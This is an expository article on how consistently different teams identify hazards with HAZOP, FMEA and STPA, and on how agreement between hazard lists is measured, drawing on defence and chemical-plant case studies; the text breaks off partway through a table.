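# Inter-analyst consistency and reproducibility of hazard identification

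## What hazard analyses produce and what it means for two of them to agree

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Chemical companies do this for their plants and carmakers for their brakes. A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm under some conditions. The team records each hazard in a hazard log, with a judgement of how severe the harm could be and what protects against it. Designers and testers then work from that log.

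A particular team writes a hazard log over a particular series of meetings, and a second team with the same drawings might well write a different one. The reliability of the analysis concerns how much the two logs would differ and what one could conclude from the difference. "Reliability" has a narrower meaning in this field than in everyday speech.

### What goes in and what comes out

The team first needs a description of the system. For a chemical plant this is mostly diagrams of the pipes and instruments. For a car it is an "item definition", which describes a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The team can also draw on past incidents. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry in New South Wales, Australia, suggest that a team look at incidents in similar plants elsewhere. Accident records cover only what has already happened,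 however, and Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, warn that they never cover every way a system can fail.

Another input is the team. The New South Wales guidelines describe a team of about five to eight people, including the engineers who designed the plant and the manager who will run it, under a chair independent of the operator. The last input is a method, which sets out the team's questions and their order.

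*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) describes an automatic emergency braking system that uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver of a likely collision and applies the brakes partly or fully. A hazard analysis of such a system might produce a log entry that gives the hazard as "the car closes on a pedestrian without braking", the cause as low sun blinding the camera, the severity as fatal and the safeguard as a radar that does not depend on light. The NSW Department of Planning lets a team record in its minutes either everything it discussed or only the key findings, so two teams could have much the same discussion and leave records of very different length.

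### Three methods applied to one braking function

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, began in the chemical industry. The team divides the design into parts, states what each part should do, and applies a list of guidewords to that intention to generate deviations from it. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, used seven guidewords, including "loss of function", "less than intended" and "not requested". Applied to the function "brake when an object blocks the road", these three give no braking, braking too weak to stop in time, and braking when the road ahead is clear, in which case the car behind may run into the back. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If they are not, the team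 notes an action and names someone to carry it out.

FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) works from the bottom up. The team lists the parts or functions, writes down each way one can fail, and traces the effect up to the whole vehicle. For example, the radar might return no signal, or a brake valve might stick. The team then rates how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur and how hard the failure is to detect, usually from 1 to 10 each, and multiplies the ratings into a risk priority number (RPN). A stuck valve with ratings of 9, 3 and 4 scores 108. Because FMEA examines failures one at a time, the NSW Department of Planning considers it ineffective at finding combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents. It could easily miss a radar fault that matters only when the camera has also failed.

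STPA, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches the method, set out four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is injury to people, and the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from obstacles.
2. It draws a control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The driver and the braking controller sit above the brakes, with commands running down and feedback, such as wheel speed, running up.
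3. It takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs), the cases in which the command leads to a hazard when given, withheld, mistimed, or applied too long or too briefly. One is that the controller withholds the brake command while a pedestrian is in the car's path.
4. It works out how each unsafe control action could come about.

This last step can identify a problem even when nothing has broken. For example, the software may have classified the pedestrian as a shadow while working as its designers specified.

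### Where the analysts choose

All three procedures look mechanical on paper, but each of them leaves a good deal to the people in the room.

Analysts first set the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas write, "A system is an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. Becker and colleagues included the pedal, the hydraulic lines and the electronic control module. They excluded the tyres, distracted or impaired drivers, and mistaken braking requests from other vehicle systems. In their diagram, emergency braking is one of those other systems, so their analysis does not cover a car that brakes on an empty road because the emergency function requested it. A team studying the emergency function would put that case near the top of its list.

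Next, the analysts decide how finely to divide the system. In a fault tree (a diagram of the events that could combine to cause a failure), an analyst can treat a pump as one component or divide it into valves and lines (Teikari, 2014, *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*). In STPA, analysts make the same decision when they draw the control structure. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing two or three pilots as a single "flight crew" at first, which keeps the diagram readable but doesn't prompt the team to ask what happens when the pilots disagree. Analysts also choose which guidewords to use. Becker and colleagues used seven for HAZOP instead of the eleven suggested in the international standard, and six for unsafe control actions instead of the four in the original STPA literature. They also note that one guideword applied to one function can have more than one meaning.

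Wording and level of detail cause differences between hazard lists that may have nothing to do with the system. The STPA handbook classes "brake failure" as a cause, not a hazard, and treats a list of more than about seven to ten system-level hazards as a sign that the team should group some of them. Becker and colleagues listed "insufficient vehicle deceleration" separately from a complete loss of braking, although they knew of a published industry example that treats the two as one hazard. Both choices are acceptable, so two lists can differ in length even when the analysts agree about the car.

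Analysts must then judge whether a scenario is credible. A HAZOP team may drop a deviation because its cause seems too unlikely. FMEA leaves less room for this judgment because, according to the NSW Department of Planning, the team must investigate any failure that can occur, whatever its cause.

Analysts make a further judgement when they rate what they have identified. Becker and colleagues stopped their FMEA before the likelihood ratings because they were not analysing a specific design and had no data to support the ratings. Carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid harm). Together these ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous development must be. Khastgir and colleagues argue that the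 governing standard, ISO 26262, leaves the rating to the expert's skill and mental model, the picture of the system they have built up from experience. They add that higher grades cost more to meet, so the industry tends to favour low ones.

Analysts choose the remedy last. In the HAZOP flowchart from New South Wales, the team asks whether a change is likely to be cost-effective and, if it is not, considers other changes or agrees to accept the hazard. Two teams that identify the same hazards and give them the same ratings can still recommend different remedies, such as a second sensor and a warning light.

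These choices build on one another, since a hazard outside the boundary is never rated. A difference in wording is harmless once somebody notices it, and a difference in boundary may be legitimate if both teams wrote theirs down. It is more serious if one team misses a hazard that the other found inside the same boundary.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it repeats an analysis. Reproducibility means that different teams get the same result for the same system. Validity means that the result matches the system's actual hazards.

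The first two are kinds of reliability, and Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, divide reliability more finely. In the definitions that Khastgir and colleagues quote from them, it is the degree to which a risk analysis gives the same results under one of these conditions:

- analysts rerun the same method;
- different teams do the analysis with the same methods and data;
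- different teams do it with the same scope and objectives, but are free to choose their methods and data.

Reruns are closest to a test of repeatability, which cannot be taken for granted. Khastgir and colleagues point out that different influences dominate an expert's mental model at different times, so the same person may later rate the same event differently. The other two conditions both test reproducibility, but a result under one does not carry over to the other. When the method and the data are fixed, a difference between two lists comes from the people and how they worked. If one team used FMEA on an early sketch and the other used STPA on the finished design, the difference could come from the people, the method or the documents, and the lists alone are not enough to tell which. The freer condition is probably closer to what happens when two companies assess similar products.

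Validity is harder to define. Aven and Heide argue that the meanings of both reliability and validity depend on the approach to risk analysis, because analysts who treat probability as a relative frequency have a different aim from Bayesian analysts, who use it to express a degree of belief. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for the Society for Risk Analysis, describes the output of a risk assessment as a set of judgements that depend on the analysts' background knowledge. On that view, two teams with different knowledge can assign different probabilities to the same event without either making an error. *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide, likewise treats the expert's mental model as the key to understanding what validation means.

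This is a reasonable defence of differing probabilities, but a much weaker one of differing lists of hazards. Whether a car with a given piece of software can brake on an empty road is a fact about the car, even if nobody on the team thought of it. So the plain sense of validity works well enough for the list itself. But nobody has the true list to check against, and accidents reveal what is on it only slowly and by causing serious harm. Research has not made up for this. For quantitative risk analysis, which puts numbers on the risks, the review *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* notes that there is much less academic work on validity than on other aspects, despite wide use in industry.

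An invented case shows how far agreement and validity can come apart. Suppose that somebody did know the truth, and that the emergency braking function has exactly four hazards:

- it does not brake for an obstacle;
- it brakes on an empty road;
- it releases the brakes before the car has stopped;
- it holds the brakes on after the obstacle has gone, leaving the car standing in traffic.

Teams A and B each list the first two hazards and add a false one, that the function might accelerate the car into the obstacle, which it cannot do because it has no control over the engine. Their lists are identical, but both miss half of the real hazards. Team C lists the first three hazards and team D lists the first and the fourth. Their lists share only one entry, but every entry is correct and together they cover all four hazards. Analysts often measure agreement as overlap, the number of hazards both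 teams listed divided by the number that either listed. By this measure, A and B score 100% and C and D score 25%.

Teams like A and B are plausible, since people who trained on the same course and read the same accident reports may well share blind spots. Khastgir and colleagues relay a similar caution, that prescribing one method for everyone could make results converge without showing that they are accurate.

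Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect, because it can reveal an error even when nobody knows the true list. If two teams used the same boundary and level of detail but their lists differ, at least one list is incomplete or incorrect. With some further assumptions, analysts can use the sizes of the two lists and the number of shared entries in a capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards both teams missed.

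### Why agreement matters

Later safety work addresses the hazards on the list. In the car industry, the team writes a safety goal for each hazard it has identified, and engineers turn the goals into requirements. Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals from nine vehicle-level hazards, then used the goals to produce 198 functional safety requirements and to draw up test scenarios. A hazard the team misses gets no goal of its own, so any protection against it comes from measures that engineers took for other reasons. It is also absent from the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, where a reviewer might have questioned how the designers dealt with it. A false entry on the list does less damage, but it diverts money and attention from real hazards.

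The usual stopping rule does not reveal the omission. According to VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, an automotive hazard analysis is complete once the team has evaluated all *known* hazards and covered them with safety goals. The guide also tells engineers to add goals for any hazards they discover later in development, but this helps only if someone discovers the omitted hazard.

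One way to check a hazard analysis is to have a second team do it independently. Khastgir and colleagues see merit in the idea but reject it as impractical for carmakers, who lack the time and staff. A company therefore normally has one hazard log per system, and cannot tell from it what another team would have recorded.

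## How agreement between two hazard lists is measured

To learn what another team would have recorded, a company needs a second hazard log, which defence procurement sometimes produces as a by-product. The UK Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to develop competing designs for the same piece of equipment, and each kept a hazard log. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two logs. Independent safety auditors first decided which entries described the same hazard, because every later number depends on this matching. The researchers could then count the shared hazards, estimate how many both contractors had missed, and compare severity ratings.

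### Matching the entries

The auditors were experienced safety engineers with access to both contractors' documents. Their comparisons fell into four classes:

- **Same wording.** One log had the "inadvertent operation" of a function and the other had the same function "inadvertently activated".
- **Same intent.** One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level".
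- **One-to-many or many-to-many.** One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. The other wrote "human error".
- **Unmatched.** Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

Even the noise entries take some judgement to match. Caseley and colleagues point out that a high noise level could also reveal a friendly position to an enemy, which is a different hazard from damage to the operator's hearing. The auditors still dealt with the same-wording and same-intent pairs quickly. They had the most trouble with one-to-many cases, because "human error" could count as one shared hazard, three or none.

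An invented example shows how much the measured overlap depends on the matching rule. Suppose team A lists 12 hazards for a braking function and team B lists 10. Four pairs have the same wording and two more have the same intent. B's broad entry "driver error" covers three specific entries in A's list, and each team has three entries that match nothing in the other's list. The table gives the overlap under four matching rules, along with a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of hazards, explained later in this section.

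| Matching rule | A's hazards | B's hazards | Shared | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording only | 12 | 10 | 4 | 22% | 30 |
| Same wording or intent | 12 | 10 | 6 | 38% | 20 |
| As above, with A's three entries merged into one | 10 | 10 | 7 | 54% | 14.3 |
| As above, with B's broad entry split into three instead | 12 | 12 | 9 | 60% | 16 |

The lists are the same in every row, so the difference between 22% and 60% comes entirely from the person doing the matching. A reader who sees only one of these figures might wrongly conclude that the teams work badly or well.

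Usability testing, where evaluators look for the difficulties people have with software, provides good evidence of this problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, asked 52 novice evaluators to match the same set of problem descriptions using one of four techniques, such as grouping problems with similar solutions. The techniques produced different numbers of matches and grouped different problems together. In another experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices match problems alone and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% whoever did the matching, but individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. A stable percentage is therefore weak evidence that the matching is sound. It helps if researchers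 publish the matched pairs so that others can redo the count.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they link records of people across databases, and they distinguish missed matches from false ones. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) explains that when either error is possible, one has to infer the shared count from the recorded matches and an estimate of the matcher's accuracy. If an auditor misses one true match in ten and makes no false ones, 35 recorded matches imply about 39 true ones.

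Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Lists of 40 and 41 entries make 1,640 possible pairs. If 35 of these are true matches, wrongly accepting 1% of the rest would add about 16 false ones. A human auditor who allows each entry only one partner will do better than that, but false matches are a real concern for software that matches entries by comparing their text.

### Overlap and the reliability ratio

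After matching, three numbers describe the comparison: N₁ and N₂, the lengths of the two lists, and N₁₂, the number of hazards they share. The number of distinct hazards found is N₁ + N₂ − N₁₂, because adding the lists counts the shared hazards twice. So:

overlap = N₁₂ / (N₁ + N₂ − N₁₂)

Statisticians call this the Jaccard coefficient. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, note that an earlier author called it "the proportion of agreement", but that term usually means the share of all cases on which two raters agree, including those that both call normal.

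An older measure is the reliability ratio in Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which compared parallel analyses of the same object. The ratio is the number of hazards one team found divided by the number that all teams in the experiment found. Suokas distinguished it from the coverage ratio, which uses the hazards found by other analysis methods as its reference, and the validity ratio, which uses the hazards that appear in accident reports. Of the three, the validity ratio comes closest to measuring whether a team was right, but it depends on accident records, which are never complete.

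The reliability ratio overstates agreement when there are only two teams. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* points out, for usability problems, that the denominator includes only what somebody found. A lone evaluator therefore scores 100%, and two evaluators with no findings in common still score 50% on average. With two teams, the average of their reliability ratios always equals (1 + overlap) / 2, so an average of 88% corresponds to an overlap of 76%.

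Some agreement measures also make an allowance for luck, and the best known is Cohen's kappa. In its usual form it needs a count of the cases that both raters rejected. Hazard lists offer no such count, because nobody can say how many possible hazards both teams left out. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, faced this with radiologists, who report the lesions they see and do not list the places where they see none. They showed that as the number of joint rejections grows without limit, kappa settles at

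2 × N₁₂ / (N₁ + N₂)

Positive agreement is the share of entries, counted across both lists, that the other rater also recorded. In scans of 84 children, two radiologists reported 230 and 192 lesions, of which 173 were shared, so positive agreement was 0.82. For the same readings, Cohen's kappa would have been −0.13, which is worse than chance, if the number of lesions that both radiologists rejected had been set to zero.

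The formula adds no information to overlap, since either can be calculated from the other. In the scans studied by Carpentier and colleagues, raters agreed more when the headings were broader. Kappa was 0.82 for 95 detailed sites, 0.84 for nine body regions, and 0.92 for whether a child had any lesion at all. Two hazard teams will likewise agree better on "loss of braking" than on the particular ways in which braking can fail.

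### Estimating what both teams missed

Overlap and the reliability ratio do not account for hazards missing from both lists, which the capture-recapture estimate attempts to do. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist marks the animals in a first catch, releases them, and counts the marked animals in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

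With hazards, the first team's list serves as the marked animals and the second team's list as the new catch. Suppose that the system has N hazards. Team 1 found a fraction N₁/N of them. If team 2 worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, team 1 should have found about the same fraction of team 2's list, which is N₁₂/N₂. Setting the two fractions equal gives

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

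and the number that both teams missed is

(N₁ − N₁₂) × (N₂ − N₁₂) / N₁₂

In an example from Caseley and colleagues, the teams find 20 and 30 hazards, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 35 distinct hazards, so about five remain unfound. Each team's detection rate is its list length divided by the estimated total, here 50% and 75%.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that one could treat the result as a prediction of validity, but the formula can predict validity from agreement only if its assumptions hold. The invented case of four braking hazards in the previous section shows how it can fail. Teams A and B had identical lists of three entries, so the formula gives a total of three hazards with none missed, although each team had missed two real hazards. Teams C and D listed three and two hazards and shared one, so the formula gives a total of six, although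 only four hazards exist and the teams had found them all.

The assumption least likely to hold is that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team will find 20 hazards, and the two lists will share 16.4, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of 24.4, which suggests that the teams have missed fewer than one hazard between them, when they have actually missed more than 16.

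When teams share training, checklists or accident reports, a hazard on one list is more likely to be on the other, which creates the same bias. Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes how such dependence leads to an underestimate, and recommends using at least three sources because dependence cannot be detected from two lists alone. The same limit applies to a hazard comparison with only two teams.

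Other errors raise the estimate. A missed match does so by reducing N₁₂, while a false match lowers the estimate. The Yemeni mortality survey *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic* describes both effects for lists of deaths. Listing a hazard that cannot happen also raises the estimate, because it lengthens one list without adding to the shared count. Webster and Kemp developed their version for literature searches in which both searchers first agree that each paper on the list is relevant, but hazard teams seldom have such a check.

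The formula also works poorly when the counts are small. It gives an infinite total if the lists share nothing, and it estimates that no hazards were missed if one list contains all of the other. Biologists often use Chapman's correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Webster and Kemp derived the exact average, assuming every total is equally likely beforehand, and found that Chapman's figure is always lower than theirs. The gap is widest when the shared count is small.

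Software engineers have tested these estimates more thoroughly than safety engineers have, because they can plant a known number of defects in a document. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48,000 inspections of documents with 30 defects each. They varied the skill of the inspectors and the difficulty of the defects, and checked whether each estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting the document. Chapman's version did best and beat the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections, found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models substantially underestimated the number of defects.

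These results are compatible, because a decision can be right even when the estimate it is based on is wrong. In an example from El Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and their company requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the detection rate at 83%, when the true rate is 67%. The document passes either way. For a hazard log, though, a low estimate is the dangerous kind of error, because it encourages analysts to stop searching. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to hold another session, but a low one is a poor reason to stop.

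### Agreement on severity and other ratings

Once two teams have identified the same hazard, they may still rate it differently. Here the ordinary form of Cohen's kappa does work, because both teams have rated every item in the comparison:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Both call the same 6 traces abnormal and the same 11 normal, so observed agreement is 17/20, or 0.85. One calls 30% of traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, they would be expected to agree on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, a total of 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)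 / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. The same calculation works for two analysts who sort 20 shared hazards into "severe" and "minor".

With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 1.00. Many hazard logs are not much longer, so a single kappa from one pair of teams is weak evidence of how well other pairs would agree.

Kappa also depends on how much the hazards vary in severity. If two analysts each pick 92% of hazards at random and call them severe, they will agree on about 85% of hazards, but their kappa will be zero because that is the agreement expected by chance. A company that has already cut its log down to serious hazards can therefore expect a low kappa even if its analysts rarely disagree. Anyone reporting kappa should also give the percentage agreement.

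Severity usually has more than two grades, and plain kappa treats confusing "catastrophic" with "critical" as just as bad as confusing "catastrophic" with "negligible". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. Li, Gao and Yu (2023) describe two common weighting schemes in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*. On a four-grade scale, linear weights give 2/3 credit for ratings one grade apart, 1/3 for two grades and none for three. Quadratic weights give 8/9, 5/9 and none. The choice between them is a matter of judgement, and Li, Gao and Yu recommend reporting both where some disagreements are worse than others.

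For numerical scores, such as the 1-to-10 ratings in FMEA, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For hazard scores, the variance of interest comes from real differences between hazards, and the rest comes from disagreement between teams. The correlation is 0.5 or below when disagreement contributes at least as much variance as the hazards do. Many researchers regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good.

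The intraclass correlation has two versions, which can give quite different results. Suppose one team scores three hazards 3, 5 and 7, and another scores them 5, 7 and 9. The consistency version ignores the constant two-point gap and gives 1.0, while the absolute-agreement version counts the gap as disagreement and gives 0.67. The consistency version is the better guide if a company works down its hazards in order of score. If the company instead acts on every hazard above a fixed score, absolute agreement is better, because the second team's higher scores can change which hazards get attention.

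With more than two teams, researchers usually average agreement over all pairs, which can hide an outlier. In the heart-trace example, pairs of the five obstetricians agree on 73% of traces on average. The average rises to 88% without the obstetrician who says "abnormal" nearly twice as often as the others.

### Two contractors with one requirement

These measures can be applied to the two hazard lists from the defence project, which concerned equipment for a land vehicle. The ministry judged the basic version of the equipment to be of medium to low risk. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on three related tasks, including the preliminary hazard list. A ministry assessor judged the principal safety engineers on both teams to be at least at practitioner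 level. The project comes close to a test in which different teams use the same methods and data, with the important exception that each team analysed its own design.

One auditor matched the logs halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor matched them at the end, without seeing the earlier results. The counts in the table come from Caseley and colleagues, and the ratios are recalculated from those counts.

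| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Shared | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Overlap | 39% | 76% |
| Reliability ratio (contractor 1, contractor 2) | 80%, 59% | 87%, 89% |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Detection rate (contractor 1, contractor 2) | 67%, 49% | 85%, 88% |

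The midpoint figures leave out some optional enhancements that the ministry later abandoned. With these included, the contractors had 46 and 40 hazards, 64 of them distinct. The paper gives contractor 1's reliability ratio for this larger set as 60.6%, but 46/64 is 71.9%. The enhancements added one hazard to contractor 1's list and seven to contractor 2's, but none of these eight was shared, so the shared count stayed at 22.

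The rise in agreement may reflect hazard identification maturing as the project went on, as Caseley and colleagues suggest, but a different auditor matched the later lists. The shared count rose by 13, although contractor 2's list had a net gain of only eight entries and contractor 1's had shrunk. So either the contractors replaced or reworded some entries, or the second auditor matched more generously. If the first auditor would have rejected 12 of the final 35 matches, overlap at the end would have been 40%, with almost no improvement. Nobody can rule this out, because the paper does not give the number of matches in each class. A simple remedy would have been for both auditors to match both pairs of lists.

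The estimated totals call for even more caution. Webster and Kemp's formula for the average gives about 14 missed hazards at the midpoint, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 1.3 at the end, with a standard deviation of 1.4. They derived the formula for searches that stop at a preset number of items, but note that exhaustive searches give similar results when the searchers find many items. The standard deviations account for chance in which hazards each team found, but not for failures of the assumptions.

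Those failures could have made the end-of-phase estimate of 46.9 hazards too high or too low. The designs differed, and a hazard peculiar to one design could never appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too high. Over-strict matching would have had the same effect. The overestimate can be at most about six hazards, however, because contractor 2 alone had listed 41. An underestimate has no such limit, because two teams using the same standard, the same method and similar checklists could both have overlooked any number of obscure hazards without this showing in their logs. Caseley and colleagues conclude, drawing partly on other work, that finding 85–86% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result, but the true figure is lower if both teams mostly found the easy ones.

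Severity ratings were less consistent than the final lists. The contractors gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity (66%). They were one grade apart on seven, two grades apart on three, and three grades apart on two, which is the difference between "negligible" and "catastrophic". These figures exclude the 11 hazards that only one contractor listed. Of all 46 hazards, both contractors listed 23 and gave them the same severity (50%).

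Agreement on the shared hazards, before any correction for chance, rises to 82% with linear weights and 88% with quadratic weights, both of which give partial credit for near misses. Kappa cannot be calculated because the paper does not show how many hazards each contractor put in each grade. If the ratings were spread evenly over four grades, chance agreement would be 25% and unweighted kappa would be about 0.54. If most hazards were in one or two grades and chance agreement was 50%, unweighted kappa would be about 0.31.

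The researchers found reasonable explanations for most of the severity gaps, and some were not errors. One contractor's design, for instance, used more toxic materials than the other's, so the same hazard was more severe there. At the end of the phase, the ministry used the unmatched entries to tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have left out.

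## HAZOP and process plants: independent teams at the same facility

The two defence contractors each analysed their own design, so some of the disagreement between their hazard logs came from the designs rather than the analysts. Since the 1980s, researchers in the process industries have avoided this problem by giving several teams the same plant to analyse with HAZOP or related methods. The teams mostly agreed on the worst accidents, but agreed much less on what could cause them or how often they would happen.

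### Parallel HAZOPs in Finland

In the 1985 dissertation that defined the reliability ratio, Suokas tested HAZOP and work safety analysis by having analysts study the same object in parallel and independently. Suokas separately compared hazards, deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (constant weaknesses in the workplace). At a bay where trucks unload ammonia, for example, the hazard might be a large ammonia release, the deviation a truck driving off with the hose still attached, and the determining factor a layout that hides the hose from the driver.

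In their summary of the figures, Caseley and colleagues report that the reliability ratio for hazards reached 100% in only one of the three HAZOP studies. The ratio fell as low as 50% when deviations and determining factors were included. If only two teams took part, a ratio of 50% for one of them means their overlap was at most 50%, and zero if both scored 50%.

Agreement on hazards is therefore a poor predictor of agreement on the rest of a HAZOP worksheet, because the safeguards depend on the deviation. If one team thinks of the truck driving off and another thinks only of a worn hose, both will record "ammonia release", but the first may recommend a barrier in front of the truck and the second may recommend more frequent inspections.

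Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search procedure, which is more like a heuristic than an algorithm. Guidewords prompt ideas, but they do not generate a fixed list that every team would reach. The type of system probably mattered too, since in one case the analysis missed more than 40% of the hazards in one subsystem. Suokas had limited time and resources and presented the results only as a basis for further research.

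In the same experiments, HAZOP scored 89% for coverage against other methods and 71% for validity against accident reports. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in a study of the whole plant. The share identified was 55% overall, 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information.

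These judgements concern analyses that nobody carried out, and hindsight may have made them too favourable. They still suggest blind spots that two teams could share. Maintenance errors were among the hardest contributors to identify, so two HAZOPs might list the same equipment failures and both miss the possibility that a fitter reassembles a valve incorrectly.

### Two European benchmarks on ammonia storage

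*Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) points out that the frequent criticism of safety analyses as incomplete had no sound basis, because the methods had received so little scientific evaluation. That year, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began a much larger comparison, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazard Analysis. By 1990, 11 teams from several countries had assessed the same ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the installation consisted of a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage.

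The teams came from different backgrounds. According to CORDIS, in one team the nuclear safety department of the inspection company Vinçotte worked with safety staff from the chemical company Solvay. Another participant, Technica, planned to run its own risk software in two modes, a fast one using mostly default settings and one with more manual data preparation.

The final results differed very widely. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) explain in *ASSURANCE* that the exercise could not analyse the sources of the differences in enough detail. A gap between two teams' final risk figures could come from differences in their training, method, data or software. The benchmark is good evidence that whole risk assessments were hard to reproduce, but it provides little evidence about whether the teams started from the same hazards.

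The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory then coordinated a second benchmark, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001 to find the sources of the differences between teams' results. Seven teams from six countries took part, including a regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. The plant was again an ammonia store, with much the same layout. The coordinators compared results after each stage and held workshops to agree a common basis for the next, so that an early misunderstanding would not distort the later stages. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

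For hazard identification, each team chose its own method. No two used exactly the same one, according to Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. The methods fell into three broad types:

- **Bottom-up methods**, such as HAZOP and the structured what-if technique, which start from a deviation or a failed device and ask whether it could cause an accident.
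- **Top-down methods**, mainly the master logic diagram, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.
- **Checklists** based on past accidents and studies, which analysts apply to one area of the plant at a time.

Every team identified the accidents that the project considered most severe. Each team also identified scenarios that others did not, and the selected scenarios differed substantially in detail. The detailed comparison reports stayed unpublished, partly because they referred to confidential documents, and the public accounts do not include the counts needed to calculate the overlap.

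The agreement on severe accidents is less impressive than it sounds. This stage covered accidents likely to cause damage beyond the site, and at an ammonia store the obvious candidates are ruptures of the tanks, pipes and unloading arms that hold the ammonia. An analyst could list most of these from a plan of the equipment. The project also picked the most severe scenarios from those the teams supplied, so an accident that no team had imagined could not count against them. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that the agreement held for the scenarios that matter to a numerical risk assessment, and that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading because the methods differ greatly in their ability to identify possible hazards and preventive measures.

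The disagreement on the remaining scenarios is also hard to interpret, because the teams compared lists that they had already filtered. Most teams removed every scenario in their lowest consequence category, whatever its frequency, and then the least frequent scenarios in the category above. The teams also defined categories such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event" differently. If a scenario is missing from a team's list, the team may therefore have identified it and then dropped it.

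### How often the same accident would happen

To compare the later stages, the teams agreed on 11 reference accidents, and six of the seven teams estimated the yearly frequency of each. They first used their own assumptions about the plant, then recalculated after the project set some of these assumptions for everyone. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for six of the accidents, calculated from the frequencies that Lauridsen and colleagues list.

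| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, some assumptions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
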